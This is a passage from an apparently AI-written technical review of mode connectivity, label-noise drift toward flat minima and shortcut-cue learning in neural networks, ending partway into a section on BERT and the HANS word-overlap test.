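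All of Li and colleagues' conditions hold on this surface, which contains a path from a solution for one cue to a solution for the other. But at a perfect fit, the squared sensitivity of the output to the parameters is 4f(x)(x₁² + x₂²), which is 4 · 1 · 2 = 8 for every example in class 1. The trace is the same at every solution, so label noise doesn't make the model drift along the path.

This also holds at finite learning rates. An SGD step, with or without label noise, can change the length of A or B but not their directions. The angle θ therefore keeps its initial value, which determines the final share of each cue. Noise of equal strength in every direction would instead move the parameters around the torus, changing each cue's share without favouring either cue.

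With normally distributed starting weights and two units, θ is equally likely to take any value between 0° and 180°. The model then takes more than 90 percent of its output from cue 1 in about 20 percent of runs, and from cue 2 in another 20 percent. With m units, A and B are random vectors in m dimensions, which are nearly perpendicular when m is large. The share of cue 1 is then close to one half, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√m), or 0.05 for 100 units. In this model, extra width therefore connects the solutions and makes those that use a single cue rare, and neither effect involves drift.

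### How much width is enough

The two-unit model needs only one spare unit because its data are simple. For general networks, the theorems mostly concern sublevel sets, which contain all the parameter settings whose loss is at most some value λ. If every sublevel set is connected, a path joins any two solutions without the loss rising above the higher of their two losses. Solutions for different cues then lie in the same connected component.

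*Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016) gives an early result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Its first example has two hidden units and resembles the one-unit model above. Two settings of the weights that differ only by swapping the two units both have a loss close to zero, but the loss reaches at least ½ somewhere on every path between them.

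Their theorem then shows that such barriers shrink with width. For a loss averaged over the whole data distribution, plus a penalty on large weights, the loss has to rise along a path by at most order m^(−1/n), where m is the number of hidden units and n the number of inputs. Halving this bound takes 2ⁿ times as many units, which is eight times as many for three inputs. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs, the factor is 2^3072, a number with more than 900 digits.

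This bound is too loose to explain what happens in practice. Freeman and Bruna had little trouble finding low-loss paths between networks of ordinary size trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and next-word prediction, but the paths became longer and more curved as the loss fell.

In *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) define a spurious valley as a connected piece of a sublevel set that contains no global minimum. They prove that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many hidden units as training examples. For quadratic units with trainable output weights, 2n + 1 units are enough, but with n − 1 or fewer, some data distributions produce spurious valleys.

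The one-unit model shows that this result doesn't imply connected solutions. Each of the model's four valleys reaches zero loss, so none is spurious, yet no zero-loss path joins them. The absence of spurious valleys means that training need not get stuck at a bad fit, but it doesn't guarantee that training can move from one good fit to another, as a change of cue requires.

Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, gives a separate condition for each of the two properties. If one hidden layer has at least N units and each layer after it is narrower than the last, there are no bad valleys, but there may be several good ones. If the first hidden layer has at least 2N units and the later layers get narrower, every sublevel set is connected. This holds for fully connected networks of any depth and for any convex loss, with activations such as leaky ReLU, which keeps a small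 slope for negative inputs. For plain ReLU, the theorem requires at least 2N units in every hidden layer.

The factor of 2 arises for the same reason that the small model needs a second unit. If N units have linearly independent outputs on the N training examples, the next layer can produce any required outputs on those examples from these units alone. The other N units can then have their output weights set to zero and their input weights replaced with those of the second network, before the output weights shift to them.

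For CIFAR-10, 2N is 100,000, while the widest layers of VGG-16 have 512 filters. The comparison is loose because a convolutional filter applies the same weights at many positions. Nguyen also notes that the theorem doesn't directly cover the convolutional networks in which experimenters have found low-loss paths. Language models fall even further short of 2N, since they train on far more tokens than any of their layers has units. Nguyen leaves open whether depth could make up for widths well below N.

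*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* connects the copies of a minimal solution that differ only in how their hidden units are numbered. Its construction has by far the mildest width condition, one extra unit per layer, but assumes that the minimal solution is unique apart from this numbering. The extra unit, initially idle, copies the input weights of an active unit and then takes over that unit's output weight. The original unit is now idle and can be used for the next move.

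But every point on such a path computes the same function, so the path never leads from one cue to another. When two cues each fit the data, the minimal network has two different solutions, so the uniqueness assumption fails. The paper does prove that its construction captures every zero-loss solution of a two-layer network, given certain smooth activations and infinitely many data points that cover the whole input space. But that data would include ducks on grass, so the cue would not be ambiguous.

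### A condition on the solutions instead of the width

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, regard the earlier width requirements as unrealistic and replace them with a property that one can check on a trained network. A solution is ε-dropout stable if, roughly, one can switch off half the units in each hidden layer and rescale the rest without raising the loss by more than ε. (The full definition also requires this when only the later layers lose half their units.) They prove that a path connects any two such solutions of a ReLU network, and that the loss along it is at most ε above the higher of the two solutions' losses.

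The proof builds the path the same way as in the two-unit model. Each network first shrinks to half its units. The second network's active half is then copied into the first network's idle half, where it has no effect because its output weights are zero. Finally, the output weights shift from one half to the other. The loss stays low during this shift because it is a convex function of the output weights, so mixing two sets of output weights that each give a low loss also gives a low loss. The two halves can compute different functions. One could rely on shape and the other on background, and the networks along the path would blend the two.

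This is the connectivity theorem most relevant to cues, provided real networks meet its condition. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested small convolutional networks with 32 filters in each of three layers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. These networks were fairly dropout stable even though they were trained without dropout.

They trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 with dropout and used a related theorem to build a path between two networks. Training loss stayed fairly low along this path. On the straight line between the same networks, the loss rose as high as 2.34 and accuracy fell as low as 10 percent, which is chance level for ten classes. Dropout during training makes the condition easier to meet, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary networks. When they trained without dropout, the first few layers behaved less well.

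No condition on width alone can guarantee connected global minima for every dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for any number of hidden units, a two-layer ReLU network of that size has disconnected global minima on some dataset labelled by a network with just two units. This is compatible with Nguyen's result because the dataset is chosen after the width and can contain more examples than the network has units.

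Their experiments used ordinary training data, with no planted cue. Applying the theorem to shape and background would require training a network on each cue and checking that both networks still perform well with half their units removed. Even then, the theorem bounds only the loss along the path, not the sharpness that steers the drift.

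## Label noise started from deliberately bad solutions

We can follow the drift by hand in the small models, but not in a full-sized image classifier. The closest test is an experiment in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, which starts networks at solutions that fit the training images but do poorly on new ones. Test accuracy rises when the networks are then trained with label noise. The paper also proves a theorem about drift along low-loss solutions, but it is less clear whether the networks in the experiment moved that way.

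### The theorem

Label noise of variance σ², averaged over minibatches of B examples, acts on the parameters with strength λ = ησ²/B. The theorem approximates the noisy algorithm by plain gradient descent on a modified loss, L(θ) + λR(θ), where R is a penalty on sharpness:

R(θ) = −(1/2η) tr log(1 − (η/2)∇²L(θ)).

A direction with curvature h contributes −(1/2η) ln(1 − ηh/2) to R, which expands to h/4 + ηh²/16 + .... As η approaches zero, only the first term remains, so R becomes one quarter of the trace of the Hessian, which matches the drift in the sparse linear model. At larger learning rates, R penalizes steep directions more than the trace does. The penalty is 39 percent larger than h/4 when ηh = 1 and about 2.6 times as large when ηh = 1.8. It becomes infinite at ηh = 2, where each gradient step lands as far past the minimum as it started and gradient descent stops being stable.

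The theorem makes three assumptions. The network's outputs must vary smoothly with the parameters, which ReLU units violate. The learning rate must stay below the stability limit by a fixed margin. Near the minimizers, the loss must satisfy L ≤ μ‖∇L‖^(1+δ) for some δ between 0 and ½, so the loss is small wherever the gradient is small.

Suppose SGD starts very close to a point whose loss is of order λ^(1+δ). Then with high probability it comes within a distance γ of a point where the gradient of L/λ + R has length at most ε. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/γ, and for δ = ½ the bound grows like ε^−6 + γ^−3. The result uses L/λ + R instead of L + λR because the gradient of L + λR is only of order λ at any minimum of L, so for small λ every minimum would count as approximately stationary.

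Unlike Li and colleagues' theorem, this one holds at a finite noise strength and does not require the Hessian to have the same rank at every solution.

### A long path, not a ranking

Damian, Ma and Lee call their result "global" in contrast to the local result of Blanc and colleagues. They repeat a local argument along a chain of reference points. Over each stretch from one point to the next, SGD stays close to gradient descent on the modified loss L + λR, and this loss falls by at least a fixed amount. The loss can fall only by order λ in total, so the chain must reach an approximate stationary point after a limited number of stretches.

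That stationary point need not be the flattest solution, and may be a local minimum of the modified loss or even a saddle. The guarantee covers only one moment before the time limit, and the parameters may leave again after that moment. The theorem doesn't rank the stationary points or predict which one SGD reaches. In the one-unit model with two cues, a network that never left its solution would satisfy the theorem, whichever cue it had learned.

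In the proof, the loss at every reference point also stays below a bound proportional to λ^(1+δ). For small λ, this bound is far lower than any fixed barrier, such as the ¼ in the one-unit model, so the theorem describes only drift, not the crossing of such barriers.

### Two bad starting points

Damian, Ma and Lee trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They made the first bad solution by full-batch training for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training set). It scored 76 percent on test images.

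The second, adversarial solution scored 48 percent. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) introduced the method used to produce it. Damian, Ma and Lee copied each of the 50,000 training images ten times, blacked out a random 10 percent of the pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. The network trained on these 500,000 copies for 300 epochs, then on the original images with their true labels for another 1,000.

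From each start, they ran SGD for 1,000 epochs, about 195,000 steps, with batches of 256 and a 20 percent chance of flipping each label at every step. They had already softened the true labels by a fixed amount while preparing both starts, so that the average objective would stay the same when the flipping began. The learning rate rose from zero to its maximum over the first 300 epochs and then stayed constant. The maximum ranged from 0.02 to 5 across runs.

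In medians over three runs, the network from the full-batch start reached the accuracy of ordinary minibatch SGD from a random start, and the network from the adversarial start came within 1 percent of it. In both cases the trace of the Hessian fell as test accuracy rose, and larger learning rates had a stronger effect.

This is good evidence that training with label noise can turn a network that has memorized its data into one that generalizes. It is weaker evidence about which cue a network learns, because neither bad solution relied on a known alternative cue, such as the background, and nobody tested the networks on images where two cues conflict.

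### Drift, instability or a jump

If the network drifts along a set of minima, its training loss should stay low throughout the run. The paper plots test accuracy and the trace over time, but it reports neither the training loss during the run nor a search for a low-loss path between the starting and final solutions. (One caption mentions training accuracy, but the text and the axis label identify the curve as test accuracy.) Without those measurements, the results can't distinguish drift from barrier crossing.

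The loss might not have stayed low, according to a rough calculation made for this reference. With cross-entropy and a network whose outputs match the flipped-label probabilities, small fluctuations around a solution raise the average loss by about η·tr(∇²L)/(4B). At a learning rate of 1 and a batch size of 256, a trace of 100 adds about 0.1. A trace of 10,000, which is within the range of the paper's chart for the adversarial start, would add almost 10. Guessing all ten classes with equal probability gives a total loss of only 2.3, so at that point the approximation has failed and the network is no longer near the solution. But the learning rate rises gradually to 1, and when it passes 0.01 at epoch 3, the same trace would add only 0.1. Drift could have lowered the trace before the learning rate became large, or the network could have left the valley partway through the rise.

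Instability could also have moved the network without any label noise. The adversarial solution came from training at a learning rate of 0.01, which is stable at curvatures up to 200, whereas a learning rate of 1 is stable only up to 2. Above the limit, tiny displacements along the most sharply curved direction grow at every step. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) summarizes work on this effect, in which SGD with large steps can settle only at sufficiently flat minima. Ordinary SGD would stay at an exact minimum, as Damian, Ma and Lee point out about their starting points, but if the minimum is unstable, rounding errors are enough to start the movement. A run without label noise from the same start and at the same learning rate would test this, but their baseline starts from random parameters.

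Liu and colleagues had already found that networks can recover from such starts without label noise. They trained on the true labels, starting directly from a network that had fitted random labels. The table gives their average test accuracies for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy reached at least 99.99 percent in every row.

| Training on the true labels | From random parameters | From a fit to random labels |
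|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Weight decay and augmentation change the objective, so a memorizing solution may no longer be a minimum, and the gradient alone can move the network away from it. Momentum closed almost the whole gap without changing the objective. It does this by carrying part of each step into the next, which at the usual setting of 0.9 makes the effective step about ten times larger. However, these networks started with a high loss on the true labels, so the momentum result concerns which solution a network reaches as its loss falls, not how it moves between two solutions.

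Liu and colleagues also measured how far the parameters moved from the fit to random labels, as a multiple of the length of the final parameter vector. Plain SGD moved ResNet18 by 0.21, just enough to fix the training errors. Adding augmentation, weight decay and momentum together raised this to 12.4. The larger figure overstates the movement, because the starting vector must have been 11 to 13 times as long as the final one, so much of the distance reflects shrinking weights.

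Other work makes it plausible that the two ends were connected. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports a path between separately trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 along which training loss stays below 0.006. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes from similar results that the solutions found in practice are all connected. But Kuditipudi and colleagues caution that searches for such paths establish connections only between typical solutions. A network that first memorized 500,000 random labels is not typical, and even if a path exists, SGD may not have followed it.

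### Are flatter solutions better?

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the claim that flat minima generalize better from another that often appears with it, that gradient descent tends to find minima with large volume, which are flat. The drift theorems don't establish whether flat minima generalize better.

The usual argument for flatness is that flat minima give simpler models, since their parameters need little precision and a short description is enough to specify the model (*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, 2026). *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) also cites experimental support from a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues (2019), in which sharpness measures were the best predictors of generalization among more than 40 candidates. Raw comparisons of sharpness are suspect because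 rescaling a network's parameters can change its sharpness without changing the function it computes. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues, 2022) removed such symmetries and still found that flatter solutions generalized better.

Rescaling shows only that some good solutions are sharp. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) proves a more damaging result, that some of the flattest solutions can be bad. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units.

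If each hidden unit has a bias (an adjustable threshold), a network can give every training example its own unit, which responds only to that example. This network fits the training data perfectly and outputs zero everywhere else. A second solution uses four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and is correct on every input. For any network of this form that fits the data, the squared sensitivity ‖∇f‖² on a training example is at least 2√(d + 1). Both solutions reach this minimum on every example, so they have the same trace and no solution is flatter.

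With d = 30 and 100 training examples, the memorizing network is right on 100 of roughly a billion possible inputs. It is as sharp as the four-unit network, so a preference for low sharpness would not move SGD from the memorizing network to the four-unit one. Sharpness was also constant across the solutions of the two-unit quadratic model, so it did not favor one cue over another there.

To see what training does in practice, Wen and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced this method, which looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. With one example per batch and small steps, SAM favours a low trace, as label noise does. The results depended on small details of the network:

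| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With bias and simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

In the network with bias, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but it generalized much worse, and its test performance began to fall after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalization, which rescales the hidden activations of each input to a fixed length, memorizing solutions are still among the flattest, but SAM found a solution that generalizes almost perfectly. Something other than the final sharpness must have led SAM to this solution, and Wen and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

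In Wen and colleagues' example, the flattest solutions include both good and bad ones. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) strengthens the objection by constructing convex problems in which flat minimizers fail to generalize and sharp ones generalize perfectly. Because these problems are convex, they have no separate valleys. The paper also proves that SAM can generalize poorly on such problems even when the loss is smooth and a perfect solution exists.

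In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn. On synthetic classification tasks, they found that a tighter boundary between classes can raise sharpness even when the network generalizes perfectly. In their large-scale experiments, weight decay, augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, which sometimes had better accuracy on new data. If the intended cue requires a tighter boundary than a rival cue, drift toward low sharpness could favour the rival.

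## Image classifiers with a planted cue: a curved path but no straight one

Damian, Ma and Lee measured how well their networks classified new images, but not which features the networks used. Lubana and colleagues planted a cue that they could later remove or move, so they could measure directly whether a network used it. They trained one network on images with the cue and another on images without it, and found curved low-loss paths between the two networks but no straight ones.

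### A box that gives away the label

The cue is a 3 × 3 pixel box in a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image. The box's position depends on the image's class, so a network can classify the image from the box alone. Lubana and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on images with boxes (the cue network) and another on images without them (the picture network), each for 100 epochs. They varied the share of training images that had a box. They repeated the comparison with VGG-13 and with two other cues: a coloured box in CIFAR-100 images, and a clothing picture attached to each CIFAR-10 image.

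Four test sets show which feature a network uses. In the last one, the correct answer is the class that the box indicates.

| Test images | Network that uses only the box | Network that uses only the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Box in the right place | Accurate | Accurate |
| No box | Near chance | Accurate |
| Box in a random place | Near chance | Accurate |
| Box in the right place, picture from a random class | Accurate | Near chance |

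A network is invariant to a change in the input if the change does not raise its loss. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes. This definition ignores how much a network relies on each cue. A network that relies 90 percent on the box and one that relies 10 percent on it count as similar, because both are sensitive to the box and to the picture.

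### A way around the barrier

Moving the box does not change the picture network's accuracy, so it also handles images with boxes. Both networks therefore count as solutions for the data with the cue, although only one was trained on it.

To find a curved path between networks θ_A and θ_B, Lubana and colleagues used the family

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B.

The ends of the curve are fixed, and the middle point θ_M determines how it bends. Training adjusted θ_M to lower the average loss at randomly chosen values of t. The curves had low loss on the data used to find them, whereas every straight line had a barrier. On the test sets with a random box or a random picture, accuracy changed along the curve, as it must when the two ends use different features.

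Curved low-loss paths also occur without planted cues. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports them between independently trained networks that add numbers modulo 97. The loss stayed below 0.0015 along the path, and ten repetitions gave similar results. But that task had no rival cues, so it doesn't test whether a path can connect networks that rely on different cues.

A loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions does not rule out drift between cues. On the ellipse, the loss reaches ⅛ halfway along the straight line between the two single-cue solutions, but label noise moves the model around the curve from cue 2 toward cue 1. Lubana and colleagues did not measure whether sharpness falls along such a curve for the ResNets, so that question remains open.

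Lubana and colleagues also state a proposition that, given enough extra parameters, a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, even two that use different mechanisms. They derive it from *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, whose assumptions do not suit a training set with two rival cues. For ResNet-18, the curves they found are better evidence of such paths than the proposition is.

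### Could the numbering of units explain it?

The straight-line barrier might come from the order of the hidden units rather than from the cues. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths typically require shared early training or a reordering of the units. A layer of 512 units has more than 10^1,166 orderings, so two networks that learn the same features will almost never store them in the same order.

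In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that the barriers are due entirely to how units are numbered, and that the solutions SGD finds can all be joined by straight low-loss lines once their units are suitably reordered. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) introduced algorithms that look for such orderings. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that these algorithms connected two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10.

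*Git Re-Basin* also criticizes the earlier evidence. Entezari and colleagues had found that barriers between independently trained networks looked statistically the same as barriers between randomly renumbered copies of one network. But the same result would appear if every pair of solutions had a barrier that no renumbering could remove.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) also distinguishes weak and strong versions of the conjecture. In the weak version, each pair of networks has some reordering that connects it. In the strong version, each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others. Only the strong version would place a group of networks in one linear basin.

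Lubana and colleagues applied one of the *Git Re-Basin* algorithms to their two ResNets. The algorithm runs the same images through both networks and, layer by layer, pairs the units whose activations are most alike. The barrier remained after this pairing. They suggest that earlier studies found connected networks partly because networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same simple features. If so, Entezari and colleagues' conjecture may hold only for networks that share a cue.

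The barrier could also remain because the algorithm missed a good ordering. Finding the best ordering is computationally intractable, so the algorithm uses a greedy approximation. *Mode Combinability* (2023) notes that the original *Git Re-Basin* results held only for layer-normalized networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual, though Jordan and colleagues (2022) later extended them to networks with batch normalization or no normalization.

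A useful control would be to match two independently trained ResNet-18s that use the same cue, with the same algorithm, and see whether the barrier disappears. Lubana and colleagues report such a control for a small synthetic model but not for their image classifiers. This problem is less likely to affect their fine-tuning experiments, because a fine-tuned network starts with its units numbered the same way as the original's.

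### A conjecture and a theorem that point in opposite directions

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two solutions must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss line connects them, after allowing for symmetries of the architecture. The converse is false, because solutions that use different mechanisms can still be connected by such a line. In the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with two cues that both equal the label, the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) use different cues, yet every point on the line between them fits the data. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception, noting that any two solutions of a linear system can be interpolated.

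Later work sometimes relies on the converse of the conjecture. For example, *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) cites Lubana and colleagues for the claim that stronger linear connectivity indicates more similar mechanisms. This claim may be a useful rule of thumb for deep networks, but it does not follow from the conjecture.

Lubana and colleagues present a theorem as a proof of the conjecture in a simplified setting, a network that averages the outputs of one hidden layer of N ReLU units. Because a ReLU is convex, the network's output on any training example is a convex function of position along a straight line between two solutions. The output equals the label at both ends. It can stay equal to the label in between only if no unit switches on or off, because each switch adds a bend and the bends cannot cancel. Two solutions joined by a flat line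 must therefore have the same units active on every training example.

Lubana and colleagues next argue that networks using cues of different complexity cannot have the same active units. In the synthetic data, a cue of complexity K splits its range into bands that alternate between the two classes. With K = 0 a single threshold separates the classes, and with K = 4 there are five alternating bands. A network needs more linear pieces to read a more complex cue, they argue, so its units are active on a different share of inputs. The argument is rough, since it gives each unit a probability of 1/(2K) of being active, which is undefined when K = 0.

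Even if we accept this step, the theorem shows only that cues of different complexity produce a barrier, which is a restricted form of the converse. Proving the conjecture would require showing that two networks with the same mechanism can always be joined by a straight line. Half of this is easy in the simplified model, since networks with the same active units on every example have a flat line between them. The proof that networks with the same mechanism have the same active units after reordering is still missing.

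Lubana and colleagues support this missing half with experiments. They trained networks with 512 hidden units on 50,000 synthetic inputs. Two networks that had learned the K = 4 cue from different starts could be connected by a straight line after their hidden units were reordered. A network trained with only the K = 0 cue could be connected in the same way to one trained with both cues, which turned out to ignore the K = 4 cue. Neither of these last two networks could be connected by a straight line to a network that relied on the K = 4 cue.

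Taken literally, the conjecture has counterexamples. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in networks with activations such as leaky ReLU, the barrier between two solutions can be arbitrarily large even after reordering the units. For example, in the model with output u·v·x, the settings (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) compute the same function, but at their midpoint the output is 25.5 instead of 1 and the loss is about 300. Lubana and colleagues exclude such pairs in their main statement by allowing for every symmetry of the architecture, but their appendix allows only for reordering. They argue that SGD almost never reaches such lopsided solutions, and the 2025 paper suggests a similar reason why they rarely appear in experiments.

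The all-or-nothing definition leads to another counterexample, calculated for this reference. On the ellipse, a model that takes 90 percent of its output from cue 2 and one that takes 10 percent count as mechanistically similar, because both are sensitive to both cues. But the straight line between them has a barrier of 0.02 that no symmetry of the model removes. The barrier is small, but it suggests that the conjecture needs a measure of how much a network relies on each cue.

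### Fine-tuning on clean images

Lubana and colleagues tested whether a network that has learned to rely on the box can be made to use the picture by further training on images without boxes. They trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, some with boxes, and then fine-tuned it on the remaining 2,500, which had none. The table gives test accuracy in percent when 60 percent of the first set had boxes.

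| Method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Random picture, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| The same, without the barrier term | 75.8 | 93 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
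| Training from scratch on the 2,500 images | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

After ordinary fine-tuning at the medium learning rate of 0.01, the network classifies 75.7 percent of clean images correctly. But when the box indicates the wrong class, the network usually predicts that class. When the picture is swapped and the box kept, it still predicts the box's class 83.4 percent of the time.

Fine-tuning on the clean images puts little pressure on the network to stop using the box. A network that uses the box when there is one and the picture otherwise fits the clean images perfectly, and it also fits the original training set, where 40 percent of the images had no box. It is therefore already in the region where both losses are low, and fine-tuning doesn't have to move it out of that region.

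Fine-tuning at the medium learning rate improves accuracy more when the original network had learned less about pictures. When 90 percent of the images in the first set have boxes, it raises accuracy with a randomly placed box from 23.6 to 49.6 percent. At the small rate of 0.001, accuracy stays near 15 percent.

In separate experiments, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned the networks for 100 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images, which have no boxes. At large learning rates, the networks stopped using the box, and a barrier appeared on the straight line between the parameters before and after fine-tuning. At small and medium rates, the networks usually kept using the box, and no barrier appeared. The exception was a network whose original training images all had boxes, which had to change even at a small learning rate because it had learned nothing useful about pictures.

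The parameters may have gone around the straight-line barrier during fine-tuning, so its existence doesn't show that they crossed a barrier. Lubana and colleagues write that fine-tuning must cross a loss barrier to switch between two mechanisms that differ in complexity, but their curved paths are evidence against this.

The results at large learning rates don't show drift either. The drift theorems assume a fixed loss function and a starting point close to a solution, but fine-tuning replaces the training data, which changes the loss. A network that has only used boxes fits the new images badly, so the ordinary gradient moves it without help from noise. Lubana and colleagues compare fine-tuning at a large rate to training from scratch, and leave it out of the 2,500-image comparison because the resulting networks often did poorly on clean images.

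### Forcing the network into a different region

Connectivity-based fine-tuning adds two terms to the usual loss on the clean images. The barrier term measures the loss on the original training data at a random point, usually near the middle, on the straight line between the current network and the original one, and penalizes any difference between this loss and 1. This pushes the network toward parameters separated from the original solution by a loss barrier, while the target of 1 stops the loss on the line from growing without limit.

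The invariance term is needed because a barrier alone does not determine what the network should use instead of the box. For each class, the term averages the activations in the network's last hidden layer over images from the original training set and over clean images, then penalizes the squared distance between the two averages. The final layer should then receive similar inputs for images of the same class, whether or not they have a box.

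With both terms, accuracy is between 71.5 and 74.1 percent whether the box is correct, random or absent. When the picture is swapped and the box kept, accuracy drops to 8.75 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing, which shows that the network has stopped using the box. A network trained from scratch on the same 2,500 images also doesn't use the box, but it reaches only 47.5 percent, so the method preserves much of what the original network had learned about pictures.

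The method works less well on CIFAR-100, where the box's colour and position together identify the class. When 90 percent of the images in the first set have boxes, the network still follows the box on 46 percent of images with a swapped picture. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also uneven, because both extra terms use the original training data and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

Lubana and colleagues take the results as support for their conjecture, and they report what happens when they remove each term. On CIFAR-10 the barrier term is not essential. Without it, accuracy with a randomly placed box is 69.3 percent, although the network still benefits from a box in the right place. The barrier term matters much more on CIFAR-100 with 60 percent boxes, where removing it raises the share of swapped pictures on which the network follows the box from 14.6 to 81.6 percent.

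Without the invariance term, a barrier can lead to the wrong new mechanism. On the images with attached clothing pictures, the network sometimes still depended on the cue but learned to avoid the class it indicated. When 90 percent of the first set had cues, the network's accuracy was 66 percent without the clothing picture and 21.2 percent with the correct clothing picture.

### One training set with several cues

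The cue network and the picture network trained on different data, so neither result is an example of a single training run selecting between two cues. The picture network's training images had no boxes. Its parameters also fit the images with boxes, but training on those images might never reach those parameters.

Scimeca and colleagues come closer to such a choice. They trained networks on simple images in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each identified the class perfectly. Over ten random starts and in three quite different architectures, the networks preferred colour by a wide margin. The order of preference matches how hard the cues are to learn. A ResNet needed about 1,200 parameters to fit labels based on colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation.

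Ordinary training almost never produced a network that used orientation, so Scimeca and colleagues made one by training on images with all combinations of the features, labelled by orientation. They made a colour network the same way, then found a quadratic path between the two with zero loss on the images where all the cues agree. The networks along this path mostly used colour, and switched to orientation only near the orientation end. Other pairs of cues also usually had a single, fairly abrupt switch. These paths have the same limitation as those of Lubana and colleagues, because the networks at the ends were trained on data that settled which cue to use.

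Plots of the loss in two random directions showed a flatter surface around the colour solutions than around the orientation solutions. Drift toward lower sharpness could therefore favour colour, although these plots don't measure the trace of the Hessian or how it changes along the path. The preference could also arise earlier, while the loss is still high, if the network learns colour faster.

Another experiment by Scimeca and colleagues is relevant to the timing. They randomly perturbed the parameters of networks that used shape, scale or orientation, then trained them for 50 epochs on images where all the cues agreed. After small perturbations, the networks tended to keep their cue. As the perturbations grew, more of the networks ended up using colour. A large perturbation probably raises the loss, so these networks had to fit the data again and came to use colour, as they would have from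 a random start. The networks that kept their cue don't rule out slow drift toward colour, because SGD without label noise barely changes the parameters once the fit is nearly perfect, and 50 epochs may be too short.

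## BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs: two clusters with different heuristics

In the planted-cue experiments, networks that used different cues had trained on different images, but BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on a large body of text, learned different heuristics from the same data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on one dataset, starting from the same pretrained weights each time. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of the classifier head, a small final layer added for the task. The models performed almost identically on new examples from the same source, but very differently on a test for a particular shortcut. Juneja and colleagues then measured the loss between these models to see whether barriers separate those that use the shortcut from those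 that use it less.

### The word-overlap shortcut

The task is natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the training set, MNLI, the premise "Finally she turned back to him" entails the hypothesis "She turned to him". A model can get many such pairs right just by checking whether the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise.

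*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set containing many pairs on which this shortcut fails. In one pair, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap wrongly answers "entailment", even though the sentence structure shows that the actor paid the doctor.

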